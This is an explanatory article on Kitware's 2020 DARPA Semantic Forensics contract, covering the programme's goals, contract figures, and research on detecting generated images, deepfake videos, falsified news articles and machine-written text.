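# Kitware's 2020 DARPA Semantic Forensics award for detecting falsified media

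## The contract and the programme behind it

In July 2020 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, awarded Kitware an $11.9 million contract to build tools against falsified media, meaning text, images, audio or video that someone has manipulated or generated. Kitware, a software company in Clifton Park, New York, has built open-source software for scientific and medical computing since 1998 and also does research in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with images and video. The contract was part of a research programme called Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), which ran from 2020 to September 2024. Kitware led a team of six universities and a second company, and three other teams worked on the same task in parallel.

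### From Media Forensics to Semantic Forensics

DARPA was already funding research on doctored images and video through its Media Forensics programme (MediFor), in which Kitware also took part. MediFor started in 2016, according to DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025). Much of this research looks for statistical traces. A camera's sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise across every photograph, and a patch pasted in from another photograph interrupts that pattern. Turek, the DARPA manager in charge of the new programme, described a MediFor system that uses this noise in *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019), a briefing for prospective bidders. He presented it as the state of the art. The system is a neural network that extracts the noise pattern and draws a heat map of the regions that someone has probably altered.

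A forger who knows about such traces can often remove them. DARPA told bidders in its *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor) Frequently Asked Questions* (2019) that sensor noise is "relatively easy for a skilled adversary to mask". SemaFor was to work on meaning instead. DARPA defined "semantic" information to include words, signs, objects and sounds, the relations among them, and their relations to the real world. Its stock example was a computer-generated face with mismatched earrings, which appears in the solicitation text reproduced in HigherGov's *Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2019). The image generators of the time could draw a convincing earring but did not reliably draw the same one twice. DARPA hoped that forgers would have to get every such detail right, while defenders would need to find only one mistake.

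The new programme also added text and audio, and it treated a news article and its photographs and video as one object whose parts should agree. It covered fakes made by hand, such as internet trolls' posts, as well as AI output, and it focused on English. Turek's sketch of the system still included detectors that examine a single image or recording, and DARPA expected the new detection algorithms to reuse some MediFor research.

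### Detection, attribution and characterization

The largest change was in the questions DARPA wanted software to answer. Turek explained them with an invented news story. The article, dated 1 April 2019 and credited to Bob Smith of NewsWire, describes a "vast, violent group" that gathered outside the US Capitol on a rainy spring day to protest cuts in Social Security. It comes with a photograph, a video and a sound recording in which a speaker welcomes people on "this beautiful spring day" and the crowd cheers.

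Detection means deciding whether someone has manipulated or generated an item. Here the software would compare the parts of the story with each other. They agree on "protest", but only the text supports "violent group", and the weather differs too. Such a conflict is a semantic inconsistency. It can exist even if every pixel of the photograph is genuine, so a search for sensor noise would miss it. However, if the software misinterprets the recording or the photograph, it will find a conflict that is not there. Turek asked bidders to explain how they would recognise such errors.

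DARPA uses "attribution" to mean deciding whether an item comes from its claimed source. The item in the example does not. Bob Smith is a technology reporter who does not cover protests, the vocabulary suggests a different writer, and NewsWire uses pictures differently. Researchers who study AI-generated media also use the word to mean identifying which AI generator made an item. Someone may learn which program made a picture without knowing who ran it.

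Characterization means judging whether someone falsified an item with malicious intent, and what that intent was. DARPA wanted this because detecting a falsification reveals little about how dangerous it is. As Turek pointed out in DARPA's *Uncovering the Who, Why, and How Behind Manipulated Media* (2019), film studios have manipulated images for years to entertain people. DARPA counted a falsification as malicious if its maker wanted a harmful real-world reaction, for example by making a story more polarising and more likely to spread.

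The Capitol story is judged "malicious" on thinner grounds than those for the other two verdicts. Turek listed the large number of inconsistencies, the unsupported word "violent" and the false claim to come from a credible outlet. A careless reporter could equally have produced the first two. Only the false claim looks like evidence of a purpose, and it doesn't show what that purpose was. Turek did not claim that anyone had solved this problem. A chart of what tools could do in 2019 listed detection across several media as "limited", resistance to new manipulation methods as "fragile" and every capability under characterization as "no". Bidders had to propose their own ways of measuring malice.

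### What Kitware won and what it promised

The Defense Department announced the award on 29 July 2020, in a notice that SDQuébec's *Contract Awards by US Department of Defense* (2020) reprints. Contract HR0011-20-C-0123 was worth $11,947,912, of which DARPA committed $1,733,340 at the start. The department expected the work to finish in July 2024. It had received 37 proposals, probably for the whole programme, because the notices for contractors with quite different jobs in SemaFor give the same number.

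The contract was cost plus fixed fee, which means the government repays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee agreed in advance that does not grow if the costs do. Agencies use such contracts for research because its costs are hard to forecast. The $11.9 million was an estimate of the costs plus the fee, and the final bill could differ from it. It had to cover the whole team for four years, or just under $3 million a year shared among eight organisations.

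Kitware (2021) announced the award about half a year later and did not state the amount. The announcement is dated 12 January 2021 at the top but 12 January 2020 in the dateline. The earlier date must be an error, since it falls six months before the award. The announcement gives the same contract number as the Defense Department's notice.

In the announcement, Kitware promised a fully automated system called the Semantic Information Defender, or SID. It would take in news articles, social media posts and technical documents "across a range of cultures" and prioritize items that carried malicious disinformation. For each item, an analyst would get an explanation of the software's assessment, a confirmation or refutation of the claimed source, and "subtle distinctions of intent". Kitware also promised to deliver research results quickly and to update the algorithms periodically as forgers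 improved.

Arslan Basharat, then assistant director of computer vision at Kitware, named the analysts the company had in mind:

- the Defense Intelligence Agency
- the US Special Operations Command
- the Department of Homeland Security
- the Federal Bureau of Investigation
- the State Department

These were intended users, and Kitware did not claim that any had agreed to adopt SID. The list fits DARPA's plans, which put the intelligence community, the military and law enforcement first and mentioned social media platforms as another possibility.

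Kitware had seven subcontractors: the company Eduworks and six universities, namely Columbia, Albany, Buffalo, Michigan, Arizona State and Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. DARPA's rules help explain the size of the team. The agency had told bidders that a strong proposal would cover all media types and all three tasks, and few organisations have experts in all of forged video, synthetic speech and the language of propaganda. Each team also had to find its own training data, which Turek had warned would be scarce and might not resemble the material the software would later have to analyse.

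### The other teams

DARPA had divided the programme so that no algorithm team would build a complete product alone, although Kitware seemed to promise one. DARPA (2021) named eleven lead organisations across four kinds of work.

Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, led the teams that wrote algorithms for detection, attribution and characterization. Each team's software was to return a score for each task, with the supporting evidence, through a common interface. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories, the integrator, was to merge the four teams' scores into one, reconcile their evidence, write the explanation for analysts and rank the items for review. Much of what Kitware promised for SID, particularly the explanations and the ranking, therefore overlapped with Lockheed Martin's part of the programme. DARPA had ruled out giving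 one institution awards for both algorithm development and integration, so Lockheed Martin would build the official SemaFor prototype, with Kitware's algorithms among its components.

Five organisations studied what forgers might do next and designed test problems based on their findings: Accenture Federal Services, Google (with the contractor Carahsoft), New York University, the chip maker NVIDIA, and Systems & Technology Research. NVIDIA supplied media generation algorithms and advice on what faster hardware would make possible, and Google contributed its knowledge of disinformation on large internet platforms. The algorithm teams were given these problems at mandatory week-long hackathons.

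PAR Government Systems, the evaluator, produced and collected the test media and measured how well each team's software worked. The plan called for an evaluation every eight months. DARPA barred PAR from building algorithms or the integrated system so that it would not be evaluating its own work.

PAR's contract to test the tools was worth $11,920,160 when it was awarded in June 2020, according to HigherGov's *HR001120C0126*, only $27,752 less than Kitware's contract to build them. SRI, which had the same task as Kitware, received a contract worth $10,991,741, or 8% less than Kitware's, with $1,713,323 committed at the start, according to ClearanceJobs' *Defense contracts valued at $7 million and above* (2020). Systems & Technology Research, one of the five that modelled threats, received a contract worth $4,849,836, about two-fifths of Kitware's. DARPA made that award on 7 August 2020 but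 did not post the notice until December 2024, when it appeared in SAM Daily as *HR001120C0129 Semantic Forensics (SemaFor)* (2024).

These are the values at the time of award, and they could change. PAR's contract later shrank by 6%, to $11,223,430, and its end date slipped from June to December 2024. Integration became expensive, with a single order worth more than Kitware's whole contract. Lockheed Martin received that order, worth $19.3 million, in August 2024 to finish the prototype, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to finish prototype system to detect and defeat disinformation* (2024).

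### The targets

DARPA split the four years into three phases and set numerical goals for each, using detection rates and false alarm rates. A detector scores how suspicious each item looks, and someone chooses the score above which it raises an alarm. The detection rate, which DARPA calls the probability of detection, is the share of falsified items that set off the alarm. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine items that do so. Neither rate means much without the other, since a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%.

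| Task | Phase 1 (18 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (12 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: detection rate, with false alarm rate | 80%, with 10% | 85%, with 8% | 90%, with 5% |
| Attribution: the same two measures | 80%, with 10% | 85%, with 8% | 90%, with 5% |
| Ranking items by degree of malice: accuracy | 70% | 80% | 85% |

The first-phase target in the first row is harder than it looks. It equals Turek's 2019 baseline for image detectors, which was 80% at a 10% false alarm rate, but those detectors worked on pictures alone. SemaFor's teams had to reach the same figure on whole news articles and social media posts. People spotted about 60% of deepfakes, which are AI-made videos or images of real people. The material was also to get harder as the targets rose, with later tests using collections of articles about one event and technical material such as a state's propaganda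 about its missiles.

Even a detector that met the final target would leave an analyst with many false alarms to sort through. If 10 articles out of 1,000 are fake, a detector that just meets the first-phase goal catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 genuine articles, so about one alarm in thirteen is correct. At the third-phase goal, it catches 9 and wrongly flags about 50, so roughly one alarm in six or seven is correct. The share of correct alarms falls further if fakes are rarer.

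That is one reason the ranking by malice mattered to DARPA, because analysts who cannot read every flagged item need to know where to begin. It was also the target with the least prior work to support it. Turek offered sentiment analysis as the baseline. This software judges whether a text is positive or negative, and it scored 70 to 80% on a related measure. Recognising an angry text is much easier than working out why somebody forged it.

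Research papers on detection often report a different figure, the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine item. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC is convenient because it does not depend on the threshold for flagging an item, but for the same reason it cannot replace DARPA's paired targets. A detector that meets the third-phase goal of catching 90% of fakes at a 5% false alarm rate must have an AUC of at least 0.855, but a detector with that AUC may fall well short of the goal.

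DARPA does not appear to have published results against any of these targets. There are no scores on its programme page, *SemaFor*, or in its March 2025 statement looking back on the finished programme. PAR's evaluations would be the most likely source for whether Kitware's algorithms reached 90%. Without them, the main public evidence of how well the tools worked is in the research papers that Kitware and its partners wrote during the programme.

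## Detecting generated images and faked videos of known people

In 2021 SemaFor's researchers tested their detectors on images from a generator that NVIDIA had not yet released. Kitware's detector was one of them, and the company published its score.

### The StyleGAN3 test

The generator, StyleGAN3, makes realistic portraits of people who do not exist. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. The first turns random numbers into images. The second receives a mix of those images and real photographs and classifies each as real or generated. Whenever it classifies them correctly, training adjusts the first network so that its next images are harder to distinguish from photographs. After training, anyone with a copy of the first network can produce as many faces as they like.

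Developers usually train a detector on images from the generators they want to catch. Luebke (2021), in *How Researchers Use NVIDIA AI to Help Mitigate Misinformation*, called this comparatively straightforward for researchers who know how the generator works. It does not prepare them for a forger with a new generator, which is the situation NVIDIA's test imitated. The company had trained StyleGAN3 on a public collection of 70,000 images. For the test, it supplied StyleGAN3 images and 27,000 previously unreleased images from the same collection. Because the real and generated faces had the same origin, a detector could not score well just by recognising differences in subject or photographic style.

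*Securing the Future of GenAI* (Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues, 2024), which DARPA's Turek co-wrote, reports that SemaFor teams detected images from StyleGAN3 with an AUC above 0.99 without training on any such images or knowing the generator's design. Luebke reports an AUC of 0.999 for a detector from the Politecnico di Milano. A detector with that AUC catches at least 98% of fakes at a false alarm rate of 5%.

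NVIDIA delayed StyleGAN3's release until the detectors were available, and both became public on the same day. Edward Delp, who led Purdue's team, called such close work between generator and detector developers "a unique situation". The collaboration depended on NVIDIA's goodwill, and a hostile developer would not warn detector developers before releasing a generator.

Other detectors did less well than Milan's, including GAN-Scanner, which Yacoob built at the University of Maryland under a different SemaFor contract from Kitware's. *GAN-Scanner* describes how the program searches the faces that StyleGAN2, the previous version of the generator, can produce for the closest match to the face in a picture. A nearly perfect match suggests that the picture came from a GAN, because a real face is slightly harder to reproduce. In its stricter setting, the program caught 60.1% of the StyleGAN3 images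 and wrongly flagged 7.3% of NVIDIA's unreleased photographs. In its looser setting, it caught 82.8% and wrongly flagged 13.3%.

Luebke gives a much better figure for the same program, up to 95% accuracy in identifying StyleGAN3 images. Yacoob's results do not support this. They include a figure of 95.1%, but that is the share of real photographs in another collection that GAN-Scanner recognised as real.

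StyleGAN3 was also more familiar than a hostile state's secret generator might be, since researchers already had StyleGAN2 to study. Even within the StyleGAN family, GAN-Scanner caught over 96% of the faces from one program that builds on StyleGAN2 but at most 38% of those from MobileStyleGAN, a reduced version of StyleGAN2.

### Kitware's image detector

In the documentation for its Generated Image Detector, Kitware (2021) reported an AUC of 0.92 on StyleGAN3 images. Given one fake and one photograph, the detector therefore rates the photograph as more likely to be fake about 80 times in 1,000, compared with about once in 1,000 for the Milan detector. With this AUC, its detection rate at the 5% false alarm rate in DARPA's final target could in principle be anything up to 97%.

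The detector takes a single image. The example command in the documentation sets a tile size of 224 pixels, so the program apparently cuts the image into squares of that size. It standardises the colour values and passes the result to ResNet-101, a widely used image-recognition network with 101 layers. The early layers respond to edges and textures, and the later ones combine these into larger patterns. The network learns which patterns to use from examples labelled as generated or photographed, and then classifies a new image as one or the other.

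Kitware does not state in its documentation which images it trained the network on, and refers readers to a set of slides for an overview of the approach. The colour settings are the ones developers conventionally use with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so Kitware probably started with a network that could recognise everyday objects and retrained it to recognise fakes.

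The method looks for statistical traces, not the other two kinds of evidence that Christodorescu and colleagues describe, which are semantic errors and physical impossibilities such as shadows that do not fit the light source. StyleGAN3's full-size faces are 1,024 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel tile covers about a fifth of the width, too little to include both ears. If the network judges each tile separately, it cannot detect mismatched earrings, DARPA's stock example. Kitware's later summary of its work, *DARPA SemaFor*, says that its image classifiers use "frequency-based features". These are also statistical traces, namely regularities in how finely the brightness and colour vary across a picture.

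Such traces are fragile, and social media sites routinely shrink and compress uploaded pictures. Kitware says in the same summary that its classifiers still work after compression, resizing and filtering, but neither the summary nor the Generated Image Detector's documentation gives scores. The available figures come from GAN-Scanner, which Yacoob also ran on StyleGAN3 images that NVIDIA had rescaled and compressed. The detection rate fell from 60.1% to about 43% in the strict setting and from 82.8% to about 66% in the loose one. Kitware's detector works differently, so its detection rate may have fallen by more or less.

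Kitware's partners at the University of Michigan contributed a second image detector, CNN Detmatch, which also tries to recognise what type of generator made a picture. According to DARPA's *Analytic Catalog* (2024), the programme's public list of tools, its developers trained it on altered copies of images from ProGAN, an early GAN. They followed a method that Sheng-Yu Wang and colleagues published in 2020. The method trains a network to recognise one generator's images, even after someone has degraded them, in the hope that it will also recognise images from other generators.

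By the end of SemaFor, GANs were no longer the main source of generated images. Most newer generators used diffusion, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture appears. Kitware's *Open Source Tools for Fighting Disinformation* reports that the company had developed methods for diffusion images as well. It cites a 2023 paper by Kitware researchers on detectors that work across generators, but gives no scores.

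### Models of one person's movements

SemaFor's researchers also worked on a way to protect people whom forgers are likely to imitate, such as Presidents Zelenskyy and Putin. Fake videos of both men circulated during the war in Ukraine. A detector can use the many hours of genuine footage of them.

This is called a person-of-interest model. It requires recordings of the person that are known to be real, about an hour of them according to Christodorescu and colleagues. Software measures head position and facial movements throughout the footage, recording the facial movements as "action units", which are standard codes for muscle movements such as raising an eyebrow or tightening the lips. The model then learns the person's typical pattern of movement, which might be a tendency to tip the head back while raising the eyebrows, or to hardly move at all. When a new video appears, the software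 takes the same measurements and checks whether they fit the pattern.

Putting a president's face on an actor does not change how the actor moves. Christodorescu and colleagues report that these models could distinguish the real person from impersonators, deepfakes, and impersonators whose faces had been altered by computer, but they do not say how often the models were right. Because a model learns from genuine footage, its developers do not need examples from each new generator. The method is also closer to SemaFor's original idea than the image detectors are, because it checks a video against something known about the world.

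Much of the published research came from outside Kitware's team. Christodorescu and colleagues cite two papers from Hany Farid's group at the University of California, Berkeley. One, *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020), acknowledges DARPA funding from a contract that predates SemaFor. *ID-Reveal* (2020), a related method, had funding from a DARPA agreement separate from Kitware's contract. Luisa Verdoliva of the University of Naples, who worked on *ID-Reveal*, appeared with Kitware's Arslan Basharat in a DARPA (2023) podcast about SemaFor.

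Kitware built its own models, which it says use biometric measurements to compare a test video with an "enrolled dataset of genuine recordings" of the person. It says its video detectors in general track facial expressions, head movements and blinking. Kitware's summary doesn't give the models' accuracy or the amount of footage they need, so the hour that Christodorescu and colleagues mention may not apply to them.

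The method requires a model of each person, built in advance, which is practical for a head of state but not for most victims of a deepfake. Getting enough footage can also be a problem. *Audio Visual Person of Interest DeepFake Detection* (2023) notes that earlier methods often needed several hours of video, more than Christodorescu and colleagues say is required. It also criticises those methods for ignoring sound, and proposes a detector that uses a person's voice as well as their face. Christodorescu and colleagues wanted further research on other camera angles, gestures, body posture and speech. A model could also mistake a genuine video for a fake if the person moves differently from usual because they are ill, injured or reading from an unfamiliar script.

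Kitware's team also had more general tools for videos of other people. The University at Buffalo contributed a detector that looks for signs of warping. Face-swap software typically generates a face at a fixed size and then stretches or rotates it to fit the head in the video, which can leave the face blurrier than its surroundings. The detector dates from MediFor and originally used all the frames of a video. According to DARPA's catalogue, the team trained a version on single frames for SemaFor's fourth evaluation. Kitware's contract also helped pay for *Model Attribution of Face-swap Deepfake Videos* (2022), a paper on identifying the program that made a face-swap video.

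### How detectors cope with newer generators

Researchers have since tested many detectors on generators from 2025 and 2026. None of the tests below is known to have included Kitware's tools, so the scores describe the field in general, not Kitware's work.

*How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 versions of 16 public detectors on 12 collections of images. It did not retrain the detectors or adjust their thresholds, because most users don't. The best detector, Community Forensics, was right 75% to 78% of the time on average, depending on the version, and the worst was right 37.5% of the time. Accuracy also varied greatly between collections, ranging from 3.2% to 99.8% for one detector.

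On average, the detectors correctly identified about 82% of StyleGAN2 images, but only 18% of images from Firefly v4, 19% from Imagen 4 and 24% from Midjourney v7, which are newer commercial generators. Most of the detectors classified most of these newer fakes as photographs, though a few were almost perfect on many recent generators.

The 2020 detector by Wang and colleagues, usually called CNNSpot, was the weakest in the benchmark. Michigan's CNN Detmatch follows the same approach. Ren and colleagues did not test CNN Detmatch, which may do better, but CNNSpot's result is a reason to doubt that training on ProGAN is still enough.

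*Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, July 2026) compared 2,000 images made by GPT-Image-2, which OpenAI had launched that April, with 2,000 photographs from Flickr. Ali collected the generated images from the social network X and ran three open detectors on all 4,000 images. Because of usage limits, Ali could check only 400 of the images with a commercial detector from Hive and with OpenAI's checker for SynthID, an invisible watermark that a generator adds to its own pictures.

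| Method | Images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2 classifier | 4,000 | 85.0% | 16.8% |
| SigLIP2 and DINOv2 combined | 4,000 | 79.1% | 5.5% |
| Community Forensics | 4,000 | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| At least two of these three agree | 4,000 | 69.5% | 1.7% |
| Hive | 400 | 84.0% | 0% |
| SynthID | 400 | 18.0% | 0% |
| At least two of all five agree | 400 | 91.5% | 2.0% |

Community Forensics, the best detector in Ren and colleagues' benchmark, missed more than 90% of these pictures, mainly because its threshold was too high. It still scored the fakes higher than the photographs. Kitware's detector could miss fakes in the same way if its user chose a poor threshold.

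Combining methods helped, and the last row of the table is better than DARPA's final target of 90% detection at 5% false alarms, although that target applied to whole news articles. Hive's detector had an advantage because it had probably trained on pictures from GPT-Image-2, which it could name as the source. SynthID's score is low because of when the pictures were posted. OpenAI's checker found no watermark in the 145 pictures posted before 25 April, but found one in 36 of the 55 posted from that day on.

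Ali's photographs were also old, since people uploaded them to Flickr between 2004 and 2014. A detector might have separated them from the fakes partly by the age of the cameras or how the two websites process images. All these false alarm rates could therefore be higher for recent photographs.

Generated images are still difficult to detect once they have been altered. *REALIS* (2026) tested detectors on images from seven generators and found that distortion reduced the average AUC of off-the-shelf detectors from 0.72 to 0.54, close to chance. For detectors that the researchers had trained further on their own data, it fell from 0.87 to 0.65. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) found that many detectors classified nearly all fakes from social media as real.

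The results for video are somewhat better. *Advancing Reliable Synthetic Video Detection*, by Trapeznikov, Mancino-Ball and colleagues, describes a 90-day challenge held in 2025. Systems & Technology Research, which had modelled threats for SemaFor, helped organise it. More than 12 teams submitted detectors without seeing any of the test videos or knowing which 13 generators had produced the fakes. The University of Naples had the best AUC, 0.93. One team reached 0.88 after training on a single generator, which supports the StyleGAN3 test's finding that a detector can recognise fakes from generators it was not trained on. The paper does not name Kitware among the teams.

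When the organisers altered the videos in ways that are common online, the Naples detector's AUC fell to 0.82. Filming a screen with another camera caused the largest drop, from an average of 0.88 to 0.62 for the top five teams. A platform that checks millions of videos would need a false alarm rate below 1%, and none of the detectors was usable at that rate.

Trapeznikov and colleagues also observe that new generators increasingly avoid the semantic inconsistencies that once exposed fakes. DARPA had expected mistakes like mismatched earrings to give defenders an advantage, but that advantage is shrinking for single pictures and videos. A person-of-interest model relies on a different kind of mistake, but the challenge was a poor test of how well such models work because its videos had no sound, and many showed drone footage, wildlife or traffic instead of a known person speaking.

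## Checking news articles and identifying machine-written text

Software can check more in a news article than in a single picture, because the article's text, captions, photographs and date can contradict each other or known facts. DARPA expected this to favour the defender, who needs to find only "one, or a very few, inconsistencies", while the forger has to get every detail right.

### Is one mistake enough?

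Many weak checks can together detect most fakes. Suppose software runs 20 independent checks on a fake article, and each has a 10% chance of finding something wrong. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%.

Genuine articles can also fail these checks, since newspapers illustrate stories with old library photographs and caption writers get dates wrong. If each of 20 checks wrongly flags 1% of genuine articles, the chance of at least one false alarm on a genuine article is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. DARPA's final target was 5%. To meet it with 20 checks, each check could wrongly flag only about one genuine article in 390, and adding more checks would lower that limit.

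If the defender waits for two alarms instead of one, the false alarm rate in this example falls from 18% to 1.7%, but the detection rate also falls from 88% to 61%. In practice, the second alarm may help less than these figures imply, because real checks are not independent. If the software mistakes a wet street for a dry one, that single error may set off three alarms, because the photograph would seem to conflict with the article, the caption and the weather records.

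The argument weakens further as generators make fewer semantic mistakes. If each check's chance of catching a fake fell from 10% to 3%, the 20 checks together would catch 46% of fakes and still flag 18% of genuine articles.

To address false alarms, DARPA's design combined scores instead of counting mistakes. Turek asked the algorithm teams for scores calibrated to how likely an item is to be fake. A library photograph would then raise the combined score slightly, and a quotation from someone who was dead at the time would raise it a lot. An analyst would see the evidence and could dismiss a harmless mismatch. In its answers to bidders, DARPA said that the algorithms need not catch every inconsistency, and that it was most interested in inconsistencies that forgers could avoid only with much more data, computing power or better algorithms.

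The plan is sensible, but it gives up part of the original advantage, because a forger can make a few small mismatches with little risk once they count for little. It also works only if the evidence that analysts see is correct.

### InfoSurgeon

InfoSurgeon is a program that tries to find such evidence in news articles. Its developers came from Illinois and Columbia, both on Kitware's team, and from IBM and two other universities. Fung, Thomas and colleagues (2021) acknowledge Kitware's contract by number in *InfoSurgeon*, alongside a second DARPA programme, so the award paid for at least part of the work.

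The program first extracts people, places, objects and events from the article's text and images. It can recognise 197 types of entity, 61 types of relation and 144 types of event. It then merges mentions of the same thing and builds a graph in which each link represents one claim, such as that the police were near a crowd of reporters. It also records whether each claim came from the body text, a caption, an image or the publication details.

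InfoSurgeon then adds background knowledge. If it can match an entity to a Wikipedia page, it converts the page's first paragraph into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For a link between two entities, it does the same with paragraphs that mention both. It also makes lists like these for the whole text, each image, each caption and the publication details.

A neural network passes this information between connected parts of the graph and learns from examples which connections are credible, so nobody has to write a rule that a building cannot burn down before it is built. Finally, the program classifies the article and each link as real or fake.

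One fake article in the tests described the battle of Fort McHenry in 1814 and claimed that the British had destroyed the twin towers of the World Trade Center. The photograph and caption showed only the fort, so they did not contradict the text. An earlier detector by Tan and colleagues, which compares text with images and captions, accepted the article. InfoSurgeon rejected it and marked the claim about the towers as false.

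Fung and colleagues tested InfoSurgeon on two collections of real and fake articles. The first had 32,000 articles from the *New York Times* and 32,000 written by Grover, an early AI news generator. For the second, they took 15,000 articles from Voice of America and produced 15,000 fakes by altering some of the facts and having a language model write new articles based on them, so they knew which claims in each fake were false. They compared InfoSurgeon with Tan's detector and with a version of Grover that detects fakes from the text alone.

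| Detector | Accuracy, *New York Times* collection | Accuracy, Voice of America collection |
|---|---|---|
| Grover (text only) | 56.0% | 86.4% |
| Tan and colleagues (text, images and captions) | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| InfoSurgeon | 94.5% | 92.1% |

The paper's summary reports an improvement of up to 16.8 percentage points over Tan's detector, although the figures in the table differ by 16.9. The gain on the second collection was 3.8 points.

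InfoSurgeon's results are good, but they may not come mainly from finding contradictions. In both collections, people wrote the real articles and software wrote the fakes, so a detector can do well by recognising machine-written prose. Grover reached 86.4% on the second collection without using the pictures. Fung and colleagues also tested parts of InfoSurgeon separately on that collection. The general representations of text, images and captions alone reached 90.4%, and the graph of claims alone reached 81.6%. Adding the graph and simple counts of matching names and events to the general representations gained less than two points.

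The program was much worse at marking the false claims, which is the part an analyst would need. Fung and colleagues measured this with the F-score, which combines the share of marked claims that are false with the share of false claims that the program marks. InfoSurgeon scored 31.3%, compared with 16.9% for guessing. On an easier set, in which the only changes were swapped names of people, places and other entities, it scored 36.5%. If the two rates were equal, an F-score of 31.3% would mean that about seven in ten marked claims were true, so an analyst would spend most of the time checking true claims.

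Sixteen regular news readers also found the fakes hard to spot. Each judged 100 articles from the second collection, and they recognised 81.2% of the real ones but only 41.9% of the fakes. Software that correctly classifies more than 90% of whole articles could help such readers, even if its explanations are unreliable. Fung and colleagues advise using its results only as a prompt for further checks.

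Kitware says it also developed models to find conflicts between text, images and sound, such as a mislabelled photograph or an AI-generated voice over real footage. Other tools produce heat maps of the altered parts of a text, image or video. The company gives no accuracy figures for either.

### Training on imitation propaganda

SemaFor was supposed to catch fakes written by people as well as by software, but there were few examples of human-written fakes to learn from. Huang and McKeown (2022), whose work Kitware's contract also supported, explain why in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*. Untrustworthy websites publish many true articles, so someone has to check every claim in an article before labelling it false. Many false articles disappear soon after publication. Fact-checking organisations keep collections, but these are small because checking takes a lot of work.

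The researchers therefore decided to generate training examples that were closer to human disinformation than earlier synthetic fakes. They first studied about 40 false articles written by people. More than 55% mixed true and false information, typically with only one or two false claims, whereas earlier generators tended to produce articles full of false statements. About a third of the human-written articles used propaganda techniques.

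Their own method starts with a genuine article and replaces one important sentence with a plausible falsehood. Some of the articles also contain an invented statement from an authority, and others have emotionally loaded wording. About 400 crowdworkers helped check that the inserted claims were false. The collection, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them genuine. The researchers released the articles and the detectors but kept the generator private.

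They then trained two detectors on PropaNews and tested them on human-written articles that the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Snopes had examined. For comparison, they trained the same detectors on articles from earlier generators.

| Detector and test articles | Best AUC with earlier training data | AUC with PropaNews |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 0.577 | 0.653 |
| Grover, PolitiFact | 0.528 | 0.604 |
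| RoBERTa, Snopes | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| Grover, Snopes | 0.505 | 0.541 |

The gains range from 3.6 to 7.7 points on a 100-point scale. The paper's summary calls them gains in F1, another name for the F-score, but they match the AUC figures.

Better training data helped, but the detectors were still poor, and on the Snopes articles they could barely tell true from false. Leaving out both propaganda techniques lowered RoBERTa's AUC on the PolitiFact articles from 0.653 to 0.618 but made almost no difference on the Snopes articles. Generating more data didn't solve the problem, because performance stopped improving once the researchers had about five times as many unchecked synthetic articles. When a human forger changes one fact in an otherwise accurate story, a detector has little to find unless it has information showing that the fact is wrong.

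### Recognising machine-written text

Arizona State University, another member of Kitware's team, worked on the easier problem of identifying machine-written text. As with images, a detector trained on one generator's output often fails on another's, and new language models appear faster than anyone can collect labelled examples of their output.

Bhattacharjee, Kumarage and colleagues (2023), in *ConDA*, propose a way to do without labels for the new model. Their method needs labelled articles from an older model and the people it competes with, plus a mixture of human and AI articles from the new setting in which nobody has marked which is which. Training has three aims:

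- The detector must classify the labelled articles correctly, including copies in which synonyms replace some of the words.
- It must represent each article and its reworded copy in a similar way, so that it does not depend on particular words.
- It must make the two collections look alike on average. This discourages it from relying on the quirks of the older model.

Ideally, only the differences between human and machine writing remain. Kitware's contract helped fund the work, and the researchers tested ConDA on text from six models: CTRL, GPT-2, GPT-3, Grover, XLM and a Facebook model called FAIR_wmt19. A detector trained only on the Facebook model's articles had an F-score of 48% on GPT-3's, and ConDA raised this to 89%. But when the detector was trained on GPT-3's articles and tested on GPT-2's, ConDA lowered the F-score from 73% to 69%.

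Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that ConDA came within 0.8% of a detector that had labelled examples from the new model. That figure matches the gap in average AUC when the best older model is chosen in each case (0.989 against 0.997). Averaged over all choices of older model, ConDA's AUC was 0.93. The lower average matters because someone facing an unfamiliar model does not know in advance which older one to start from.

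ConDA had the same problem with news articles written by GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. Starting from the Facebook model gave an AUC of 0.877, and starting from GPT-2 gave 0.831. The other four choices gave AUCs between 0.626 and 0.73, below the 0.77 of DetectGPT, an existing detector that needs no labelled examples.

Machine-written text is even harder to identify when it is short. In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) considered a hacker who takes over a trusted Twitter account and uses a language model to write its posts. A single tweet gives little evidence of this, but a change in style across many tweets may show when the takeover happened.

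Their program measures features of each tweet, such as sentence length, punctuation and variety of vocabulary, and looks for abrupt changes in each feature over the timeline. If at least 15% of the features change, the program reports a change of author and places it at the tweet where the most features change. This is a small version of DARPA's plan to combine weak evidence. In timelines of 25 tweets, the program found the exact point of change 82.2% of the time and came within two tweets of it 89.2% of the time.

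Adding the same kinds of style features to a standard detector also helped with single tweets, raising its accuracy from 80.7% to 87.5%. With 20 tweets examined together, the standard detector was already right 98.1% of the time, and the features added only about one percentage point.

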